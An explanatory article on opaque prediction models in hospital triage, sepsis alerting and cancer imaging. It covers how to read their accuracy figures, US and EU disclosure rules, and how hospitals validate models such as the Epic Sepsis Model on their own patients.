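# Black-box prediction models in hospital triage and cancer diagnosis: what clinicians can verify and what they cannot

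## What these models do and where hospitals use them

A prediction model is software that uses a patient's data or images to score the chance of a condition or event. Hospitals have used simple ones for decades. APACHE IV, for instance, uses an intensive-care patient's age, diagnosis and test results to estimate the chance of dying in hospital. Newer models learn their calculation from the records of past patients. Hospitals use these newer models to warn of sepsis (a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs), to rank emergency patients by urgency, and to find signs of cancer in X-rays, skin photographs and tissue slides.

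Clinicians often cannot follow how such a model reaches its score because the maker keeps the calculation secret, the calculation is too complex, or both. A model like this is called a black box. How much this matters depends on when staff see the score during a patient's care and what they do in response.

### Where the score enters

A hypothetical 74-year-old man arrives by ambulance with a fever and new confusion. A triage nurse, who decides how soon a doctor must see him, records his age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and temperature, and a line or two of notes. In many US hospitals, the nurse assigns an urgency level from 1 (immediate) to 5. If the hospital also runs an urgency model, the software uses the same entries to suggest a level or estimate the probability that he will need intensive care. The nurse sees this result before choosing a level, so it can change his place in the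 queue. If the result understates his urgency and the nurse follows it, he will wait longer than he should.

An hour later his chart holds blood results, a doctor's note and some drug orders. A sepsis model inside the electronic health record (the software in which staff keep patients' charts) recalculates his score at intervals from whatever the chart contains. Nothing visible happens until the score passes the threshold, the value above which the model raises an alert or changes what happens to the patient. Then a nurse or doctor gets a message, or in some hospitals a separate team sees the alert on a dashboard. Staff usually look at him again, take blood cultures and consider early antibiotics, which a doctor still has to order. If he moves to a ward, a deterioration model estimates his risk of a broader set of emergencies, such as cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care,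 and a high score can bring a rapid-response team to his bed.

Breast screening works differently because the patient is well. A hypothetical 56-year-old woman has two X-ray images taken of each breast and goes home. In many European programmes, two radiologists then read the images independently, while in the United States one usually does. An image model can analyse the images first and return a score for the whole examination, often with marks on suspicious regions. Some programmes show the radiologist the marks. Others use the score to sort examinations, as in the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, where it determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. The woman is then either recalled for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, or sent a letter giving her the all-clear. If the all-clear is wrong, the error may not be discovered for a year or more.

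Other image models are used at similar points in care. A model can move a scan with a suspected brain bleed to the top of a hospital's list so that a radiologist opens it sooner. A skin model scores a photograph of a mole, and a clinic may use the score to choose between an urgent dermatology appointment and reassurance. A pathology model marks the regions of a digitised biopsy slide that a pathologist should examine first. A missed case is more dangerous when a low score means that no specialist looks at all. A patient with melanoma may never get a dermatology appointment, while a pathologist who opens every slide anyway can still catch what the model missed.

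### Secret formulas and calculations nobody can follow

The phrase "black box" covers two problems with different remedies.

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the largest US vendor of hospital record systems supplied to its customers, is an example of secrecy. Its mathematics is a logistic regression, a method that statisticians have used for decades. The software multiplies each item in the chart by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

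risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here each x is an item such as heart rate or age, each b is its weight, and b₀ is a constant. A doctor with the list of weights and a calculator could reproduce any score and see which items raised it. Epic did not publish the weights. The obstacle is commercial, and a contract or regulation could remove it.

A neural network that scores mammograms is opaque for another reason. It calculates each score from the brightness of millions of pixels, using many layers of arithmetic and millions of weights set during training. Even if the maker published all the weights, a radiologist would still not learn why one woman's images scored 8 out of 10 and another's scored 3. Disclosure would be useful because outside researchers could run and probe the network, but it would not give anyone a chain of reasoning to check against the patient.

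### Accuracy, counted on 1,000 invented patients

A hospital can compare a model's alerts with what later turned out to be true, regardless of why the model is opaque. Suppose 1,000 patients pass through an emergency department, 50 of them have sepsis, and a model flags 135.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

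Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (40 of 135, or about 30%). A nurse who answers these alerts will find sepsis in fewer than one patient in three, even though the model's specificity is 90%.

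The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of a model. This model classifies 895 of the 1,000 patients correctly, but one that never flagged anyone would get 950 right.

PPV also depends heavily on how common the condition is. Keep the same sensitivity and specificity, but move to a screening clinic where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer. The model now flags about 5 of the 6 women with cancer and about 99 of the 994 without it, so the PPV falls below 5%. In general,

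PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition. A PPV from one hospital therefore does not carry over to another with a different mix of patients, even if the model works equally well in both.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. If the emergency department lowers it, the model might catch 46 of the 50 septic patients and flag 240 of the others. Sensitivity rises to 92%, specificity drops to about 75%, and staff have 286 alerts to answer instead of 135. Accuracy measures can't settle whether catching six more patients is worth 145 more false alarms, so someone has to make that judgement by weighing staffing and harm.

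Researchers can compare models without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 50 septic and 950 other patients form 47,500 possible pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 means that the septic patient has the higher score in 42,750 of them (a tie counts as half). The AUROC measures only ranking, not how many alerts staff will get or whether a score of 20% means a risk of 20%.

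Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but a patient whose real risk is 20% now gets a score of 10% and falls below a 15% treatment threshold. Conversely, a model that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 5% would match the overall rate of sepsis but be useless for choosing whom to treat.

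All these numbers depend on the reference label, which is the later finding (a biopsy result, criteria in the chart, or a death) that the hospital uses to judge whether a prediction was right. A biopsy is a fairly reliable label for cancer. Sepsis has no single decisive test, so two hospitals using different chart criteria could look at the same patients and count 50 cases at one and 70 at the other, then calculate different sensitivities for the same model.

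### How many hospitals use them, and how many check

The broadest US figures come from a survey that the American Hospital Association sends to hospitals' chief executives each year. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief based on the survey, estimated that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Predicting the risks of inpatients was the most common use. Adoption was higher among hospitals that belonged to a larger system (86%, against 37% of independent ones) and among those with the leading vendor's record system (90%, against 50% of the rest).

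In a newer survey, 69% of hospitals reported using some form of predictive AI in 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, also found that 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks and 55% used it to help interpret medical images. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 71%, because the 2025 questions also covered models outside the record system and the analysis counted "don't know" as not using AI, whereas the federal brief left out such answers. Hospitals most often got predictive models from their record vendor, but 73% of those using AI for images got it only from other sources.

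Not every hospital that uses these models checks them. In the 2023 survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to a *Health Affairs* study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. MedTech Dive reported that 61% of those hospitals had evaluated accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients. So about 40% of all hospitals used a model and reported checking its accuracy on their own data.

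Other analyses of the same survey give higher numbers because they define checking differently. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals using models in 2023 had checked the accuracy of at least a few of them, and 63% had checked all or most. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used the stricter definition in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* and found that the share checking accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, while the share checking bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. But the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models also rose, from 1.0% to 16.8%.

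Hospitals reported all of this themselves. About half of them responded in 2024, and although the analysts reweighted the answers to represent the whole country, reweighting cannot correct exaggerated answers. Nong's team warned that excitement about AI and worry about bias could have led hospitals to overstate both their use and their evaluation of these models. A yes also doesn't establish much about the quality of an evaluation, since a hospital that compared a few dozen alerts with charts can give the same answer as one that followed every patient for a year.

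According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team listed several reasons why hospitals do not check their models, namely cost, a lack of technical capacity and financial incentives, and a belief that nobody requires it. The hospitals with the least capacity to check their models are also the most likely to need to. In *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, Nong told McDill (2025) that rural and other poorly resourced hospitals buy models off the shelf, and that the makers may have designed them for quite different patients.

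### A language model on Boston emergency records

Most of the models in these surveys produce one score for one condition. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply, can propose diagnoses for almost any patient. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's model o1 on 76 real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave o1 and two experienced physicians the text of each chart as it stood at three moments. Each produced a list of up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from o1.

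| Lists with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, this comes to 51 patients for o1, compared with 42 and 38. The blinding worked well, since the graders mostly answered "can't tell" when the researchers asked them to guess the source. The grades were less reliable, because the two graders agreed on only 54% of them before discussing their differences.

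OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, almost seventeen months before the paper appeared, and the researchers note that newer models had replaced the version used in most of their experiments. They expect newer models to do as well or better, so the age of o1 is no reason to dismiss the result. The study's design limits the result more. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in more detail (the published version dropped "superhuman" from the title). The researchers used only cases of patients whom the hospital went on to admit to general medicine or medical intensive care, which excluded the many people whom an emergency department examines and sends home. The two comparison physicians were internists, not emergency doctors. The two graders had also determined each patient's final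 diagnosis from the full record.

The study also did not test triage as nurses perform it. The text o1 received at the first stage already included the nurse's urgency level and presumptive diagnosis. o1 had to name the disease, but the authors concede that emergency decisions are often about who goes first, where the patient goes next and what to do immediately. A comparison from a separate experiment on teaching cases may be more relevant to triage. In that experiment, an earlier release, o1-preview, did not list significantly more of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss than attending physicians or residents did.

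The physicians, like the model, worked only from text, without seeing or hearing the patient. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the paper does not analyze where or for whom o1 fails, so its errors might cluster among elderly patients or people who speak little English. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a project to build an open alternative, objected in the same collection that o1 is a closed commercial system whose training data is a trade secret. The model is a black box in both senses, because it is closed and because its calculation would be unreadable even if its weights were published.

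### Four questions about any model

Suppose the sepsis alert has just appeared for the 74-year-old man. If the hospital knows which inputs the model uses, a nurse can often check them within minutes, by retaking his blood pressure or noticing that a blood result belongs to another patient.

The reference label used to check this prediction may arrive days later or never, and early antibiotics can make it unclear. The doctor therefore has to act on a probability together with what the examination shows.

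A hospital can check how accurate a model is on average for its own patients without seeing the formula, by comparing many past patients' scores with their outcomes. This doesn't show whether the model is right about a particular patient. If 40 of 135 patients flagged for sepsis have it, the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 30%, but clinicians can't tell from that figure which of the flagged patients are the 40.

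A correct alert can fail to help a patient if the doctor has already ordered the antibiotics or the staff have stopped reading alerts. To find out whether using a model helps patients, the hospital has to compare patient outcomes when clinicians have the model with outcomes when they do not.

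## Reading what the manufacturer and the regulator disclose

A hospital usually first learns about a model from a brochure, a user manual, perhaps a validation study and, for some products, a regulator's public summary. Reading these takes little effort and can rule out a badly suited model before the hospital uses it on patients.

### Six things a buyer should be able to find

Buyers need to know a model's reference label, the criterion used to classify past patients in the training data, because the word "sepsis" on a brochure doesn't specify what the model predicts. If the manufacturer counted every patient who was given antibiotics for a suspected infection as septic, the model learned to predict doctors' suspicions, and patients whose sepsis was missed were labelled as not septic. An urgency model trained on nurses' past triage levels will repeat their mistakes as well as their good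 judgement. For a cancer model, "no cancer" could mean that an examination two years later was clear, or only that nobody took a biopsy.

The buyer should then check which patients were in the training data. If the maker left out children, pregnant women or people on dialysis, it has no evidence of how reliable the model's scores are for them, but the software may score them anyway. Even a training set of 200,000 people can include only a few dozen transplant recipients, so a hospital needs a breakdown by patient group to tell whether the model was trained on patients like its own.

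A sepsis model's reported figures can exaggerate its usefulness most when they ignore the timing of alerts. In the invented emergency department, the model flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis. If 25 of those 40 alerts came after a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, the model gave useful warning for only 15 of the 50, or 30%. The manufacturer can still truthfully report a sensitivity of 80% in its brochure. To rule this out, the buyer has to know when the software starts scoring patients, how often it recalculates, and how early an alert had to come for the manufacturer to count it as correct.

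A hospital can use the list of a model's inputs to check whether it can supply them. Suppose the model depends on blood lactate, which rises in severe sepsis, but the wards seldom order the test. Many programs replace a missing result with a typical value, which can give a very sick patient a low risk score. The list may also show that the model uses orders for blood cultures. A high score would then partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion, so it wouldn't be an independent second opinion.

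Accuracy figures are of little use for planning unless the manufacturer states the threshold at which they were measured. A brochure for the invented department's model could accurately advertise "sensitivity up to 92%, specificity up to 90%" even though the two figures come from different thresholds. An AUROC alone is not a substitute for the missing threshold.

Finally, the buyer should check who tested the model, on which patients, and whether the tested version is the one on sale. A model tested on the patients it was trained on will appear more accurate than it is, because it has partly memorised them. Testing on later patients from the same hospital is fairer, and testing by outside researchers at hospitals that supplied no training data is better still. Performance measured independently can be well below the vendor's own figures.

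### The US exemption for software a clinician can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software, but only if a clinician can independently review the basis of its recommendations.

FDA explains how it reads the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on January 6 and reissued on January 29. To escape device regulation, software must meet all four of these criteria:

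1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
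4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend anyone to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The first criterion excludes software by the type of data it handles. FDA counts X-rays, CT scans, pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images, along with any picture taken for another purpose if software analyses it for a medical one. A "pattern" means repeated measurements of a signal. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, but a single blood glucose result is ordinary medical information. Occasional routine vital signs generally aren't a pattern either. FDA acknowledges a continuum between ordinary medical information and patterns. A deterioration model that uses a nurse's periodic observations could meet the first criterion, but one that analyses a bedside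 monitor's continuous output would not.

Under FDA's guidance, software meets the third criterion if it offers options, such as a prioritised list of treatments, but not if it gives a single specific instruction. However, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, FDA will use "enforcement discretion", meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

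FDA does not extend that leniency to urgent predictions. In one of its examples, a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test qualifies for the exception, but the same program predicting an event in the next 24 hours does not. Similarly, software that estimates the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant can qualify, but software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, so that staff can escalate care at once, does not.

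For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that makers describe the intended users and patients, the required inputs, the general method, the data it is based on and the results of validation studies. FDA wants this explanation in plain language, however complex or proprietary the software is. The output should also alert the clinician when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. These recommendations cover much of what a buyer needs, but the list omits the threshold and the timing of predictions.

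This is still fairly weak verification. FDA accepts a summary of the general approach, giving "AI/ML techniques" as an example, and does not ask for the model's weights. A doctor could therefore receive everything on the list and still be unable to reproduce a single score. FDA adds that it helps to understand how the logic was applied to the particular patient, but it does not make clear how much of that a maker must provide when the logic is a neural network. Its recommendations are also not binding, so a maker may satisfy the criterion in another way.

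FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive task to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having better evidence against it. People can follow bad advice, or fail to act because no alert prompted them, and FDA expects the bias to be stronger when a decision is urgent.

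### Where a sepsis alert and a mammogram reader fall

The sepsis alert for the 74-year-old man probably meets the first two criteria if the model uses chart entries such as laboratory results and occasional blood pressure readings. It fails the fourth because staff have to respond quickly to possible sepsis, so under FDA's reading the alert is a device. Publishing the formula would not change this, because the clinician would still lack the time to review it. An urgency model that a triage nurse consults before choosing a level is also a device under this reading.

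A maker could reply that its score only prompts a second look during the shift, without directing anyone, but FDA's 24-hour example makes that hard to argue. An exemption is easier to defend for a model that estimates, at discharge, a patient's chance of returning within a month. Such a model could well qualify if its maker discloses enough.

Software that analyses mammograms fails the first criterion, so it is a device however well it explains its output. Software that doesn't analyse images can be exempt, even if it advises on the same disease. FDA's examples of exempt functions include software that takes family history, earlier mammogram results and the status of BRCA1 (a gene linked to breast cancer) from the record and suggests more frequent screening.

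It is less clear whether the language model in the Boston study would be regulated as a device. FDA's examfor the single-recommendation exception include software that proposes diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. But at triage, such software would probably still be regulated as a device because of the rule on time-critical decisions.

A model can meet the definition of a device even if its maker never sought authorisation, so a hospital cannot assume that FDA has reviewed the product it is considering. The hospital should ask the vendor for the authorisation, find the public summary that FDA posts with it, and check that the intended use and version in the summary match what the vendor is offering.

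### The "source attributes" and their repeal

US hospitals briefly had another way to get these answers. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the certification programme for record software. Its HTI-1 rule required developers of certified systems to give users facts, called source attributes, about the predictive tools they supplied. ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023) gives January 1, 2025 as the start date.

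According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the repeal, the 31 attributes for a predictive tool included who built and paid for it, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and maintenance plans. Developers also had to manage these tools' risks.

ONC dropped from its final rule a proposed requirement that software clearly indicate when the attributes describing another company's model were unavailable, according to Healthcare IT News' *ONC inks final health IT certification rule*. As a result, a hospital that runs an outside company's model through its record system may get no warning that this information is missing.

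In December 2024, ONC's leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and vendors, "show me the source attributes!" The same office proposed to abolish those attributes on December 29, 2025, in HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5.

ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026 and published it two days later. The removal of the source attributes takes effect on December 28, 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule removes the duties to support the attributes, to let users see and modify them, and to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC dropped much of its original proposal, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of 34, but it kept the removal of the source attributes.

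Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The evidence about clinicians came from developers, according to National Law Review, and developers bear the cost of complying.

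TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reported that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that the repeal would leave them to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Some commenters pointed out that the actual readers of the disclosures were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software.

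That last objection seems to me the strongest reply to ONC. Low use at the bedside is weak evidence that a page about training data is useless, because a nurse has no reason to open it and a purchasing committee may need it only once. ONC's appeal to FDA is also incomplete, because software that meets the four criteria is exempt from FDA's device review and can go on sale without it. Makers of exempt software still have some reason to write down much the same facts, since FDA recommends them for the fourth criterion.

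From December 28, a US hospital that wants the source attributes will have to get them through its contract. ONC expects long-established features of record software to survive without a mandate, and it points to a survey in which 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system in 2024. That reasoning is weaker for source attributes, which vendors have had to supply for less than two years. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), ONC assumes in its analysis that developers will invest what they save under the rule and not cut their prices.

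Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital buying off the shelf has less bargaining power. ONC has left open the possibility of returning to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, but Legal 500 could not tell whether that would bring new disclosure duties.

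### Two routes to "high-risk" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires makers of "high-risk" systems to give a good deal of information to the organisations that use them. Hospital models can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

The EU AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses, in point 5(d) of Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk, but never those that profile individuals. Profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's health, so a model that scores each patient's urgency is unlikely to be exempt.

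A cancer-detection model falls into the EU AI Act's high-risk category through medical device law. Article 6(1) makes an AI system high-risk if it is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and if that law requires an outside body to assess it. Annex I includes the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whose Rule 11 places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or above. Those classes require an outside assessment. A sepsis alert would normally be high-risk for the same reason. Europe has no counterpart to the American exemption, so a manufacturer cannot leave the high-risk category by explaining its software well.

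The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed them when it entered into force on July 27, 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage model that its maker also sells as a medical device could arguably fall under both dates, so a hospital should ask which one the maker is working to.

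Once the duties apply, Article 13 will require makers to supply instructions that let a hospital interpret the output and use it appropriately. The maker must state:

- the intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy, with the metrics behind it, and any known circumstances that could affect it;
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- the measures for human oversight under Article 14, and the maintenance the system needs.

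The maker must also describe, "when appropriate", how the model performs for particular groups of patients, and the input data or other relevant facts about the training and test data. The qualifier "when appropriate" leaves room for dispute over the details a buyer most needs. Neither Article 13 nor FDA's guidance requires anyone to give the hospital the model's formula.

### One manual, two hospitals

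Suppose a vendor answers every question honestly. In a careful outside test, its sepsis model had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at the vendor's recommended threshold. Two hospitals buy the model, and each has 20 sepsis cases among 1,000 patients.

In the first hospital, the model performs as it did in the test. It flags 16 of the 20 septic patients and 98 of the others, which makes 114 alerts and 4 missed cases. In the second, nurses record vital signs less often, so the model works from older readings and its sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. It now flags 12 septic patients and the same 98 others. Staff are unlikely to notice that they see 110 alerts instead of 114, but the number of missed cases has doubled to 8.

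Both hospitals have the same accurate manual, but the second can find its 8 missed cases only by comparing the model's scores with its own patients' outcomes.

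## Testing a triage or sepsis model on the hospital's own patients

Local validation means measuring a model's accuracy on the hospital's own patients. The hospital needs every score the model produced, the time of each score, and patient records showing what happened afterwards. The counting is easy, and the result depends much more on what the staff decide beforehand: which patients to include, how to define sepsis, when a score comes too late to help, and where to set the threshold.

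The Epic Sepsis Model is the best illustration, because several research teams have tested it and made these decisions differently. Epic released version 1, the secret logistic regression, in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. Version 2 combines the outputs of many decision trees, so it would be hard to follow even if Epic published it. A hospital system can retrain it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters (visits or stays) at four US health systems. They report that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

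A hospital can't substitute somebody else's result for its own test. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, with more than 2.3 million patients. Version 1 of the sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. For Epic's deterioration index, the figure was 0.79, close to Epic's own 0.80.

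These averages are a poor guide to how a tool will perform at any one hospital. For each of the five tools with enough studies to pool, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. In one network of nine hospitals, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

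### Which patients to include

Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, tested version 2 on 198,494 adult encounters in 2024. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 across all encounters. About two thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department. Among those admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

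The model and its scores were the same in both calculations. But a test that includes everyone counts it as a success when the model ranks a man with pneumonia and low blood pressure above a woman with a sprained ankle, which doctors can do without software. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that mainly wants alerts for the patients it admits.

Some exclusions follow from the manufacturer's advice. Epic recommends ignoring any version 2 score from the first hour of care if the patient has no complete blood count yet (a routine test of blood cells), because early scores are erratic. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, since they had no valid score. These patients made up 9.8% of septic patients at Emory Healthcare, 15.4% at Oregon Health & Science University, 20.0% at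 MetroHealth in Cleveland and 30.1% at the University of Michigan.

The exclusion is fair for measuring how the model performs once it has the data it needs, but misleading if the hospital wants to know how many of its septic patients would get a useful alert. Nearly a third of Michigan's septic patients could not have had one. Doctors may well have recognised many of them on arrival, but the model's accuracy figures don't measure that. A hospital should publish the size of the excluded group beside its results, and may be able to shrink the group by running blood counts sooner.

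### What counts as sepsis

Sepsis has no decisive test, so the hospital has to write a rule that software can apply to charts. Three rules are common in the United States. Sepsis-3, a research definition, includes patients whose organ function worsens around the time a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. SEP-1, which Medicare uses in hospital quality reporting, requires at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, plus organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses for surveillance, requires organ dysfunction and a sustained course of antibiotics.

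Dutta and colleagues applied all three to the same encounters and the same scores:

| Rule | Septic encounters | Share of all encounters | Median hours from arrival to sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 2.0% | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 2.9% | 4.1 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 1.2% | 5.8 | 0.94 |

A vendor could quote an AUROC of 0.94 and a critic one of 0.85, and both would be right. The AUROC rises with the time from arrival to sepsis, which probably explains part of the difference, because a rule that dates sepsis later gives the model more of the chart to work from. If so, the 0.94 is higher partly because the model is warning later.

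A more awkward weakness of Sepsis-3 is that it requires cultures and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated never count as septic. The test therefore treats a correct alert for such a patient as a false alarm and doesn't count a missed one as an error. These are the patients the hospital bought the model to find. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves them out. The only remedy is for doctors to read a random sample of charts, including those of patients who got no antibiotics.

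The first public dispute over the model also arose from the choice of label. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified septic patients from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the CDC. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically useful one.

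At a threshold of 6, version 1 flagged 6,971 of the Michigan hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. According to TechTarget, Epic replied that in real time the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Those patients could have benefited, but staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 hospitalisations to find each one.

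### Scores that came too late

Suppose a doctor orders blood cultures for the 74-year-old man at 10:00 and antibiotics at 10:20. His score passes the alert threshold at 11:00, and he meets the criteria for sepsis at 11:30. In a test that includes every score from before 11:30, the model gets credit for half an hour's warning, although the doctor acted an hour before the alert. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so the antibiotic order may have caused the alert.

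To remove this contamination, the hospital has to discard every score produced after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) did this for version 1 in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign of suspicion. In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, such an order came before the patient met the criteria.

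| Scores kept | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores from before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores from before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the last rule, version 1 was no better than guessing. Predicting earlier is harder, so the model's reliance on clinicians' actions doesn't explain the whole fall. Kamran and colleagues checked this by building a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for version 1 of Epic's model. If having less data lowered both models' AUROC equally, a little over half of version 1's fall came from the harder task and the rest from its dependence on what clinicians had done.

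Version 2's performance drops much less. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the clinicians' first order, its AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 at each of the four systems. The median correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the system.

The evidence from Mass General Brigham is more mixed. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. They conclude that accuracy did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the drop to 0.75. However, another accuracy measure rose in the lactate analysis, so that cut-off may have changed the mix of patients as well as the timing of the scores. A hospital should test each type of order as a separate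 cut-off.

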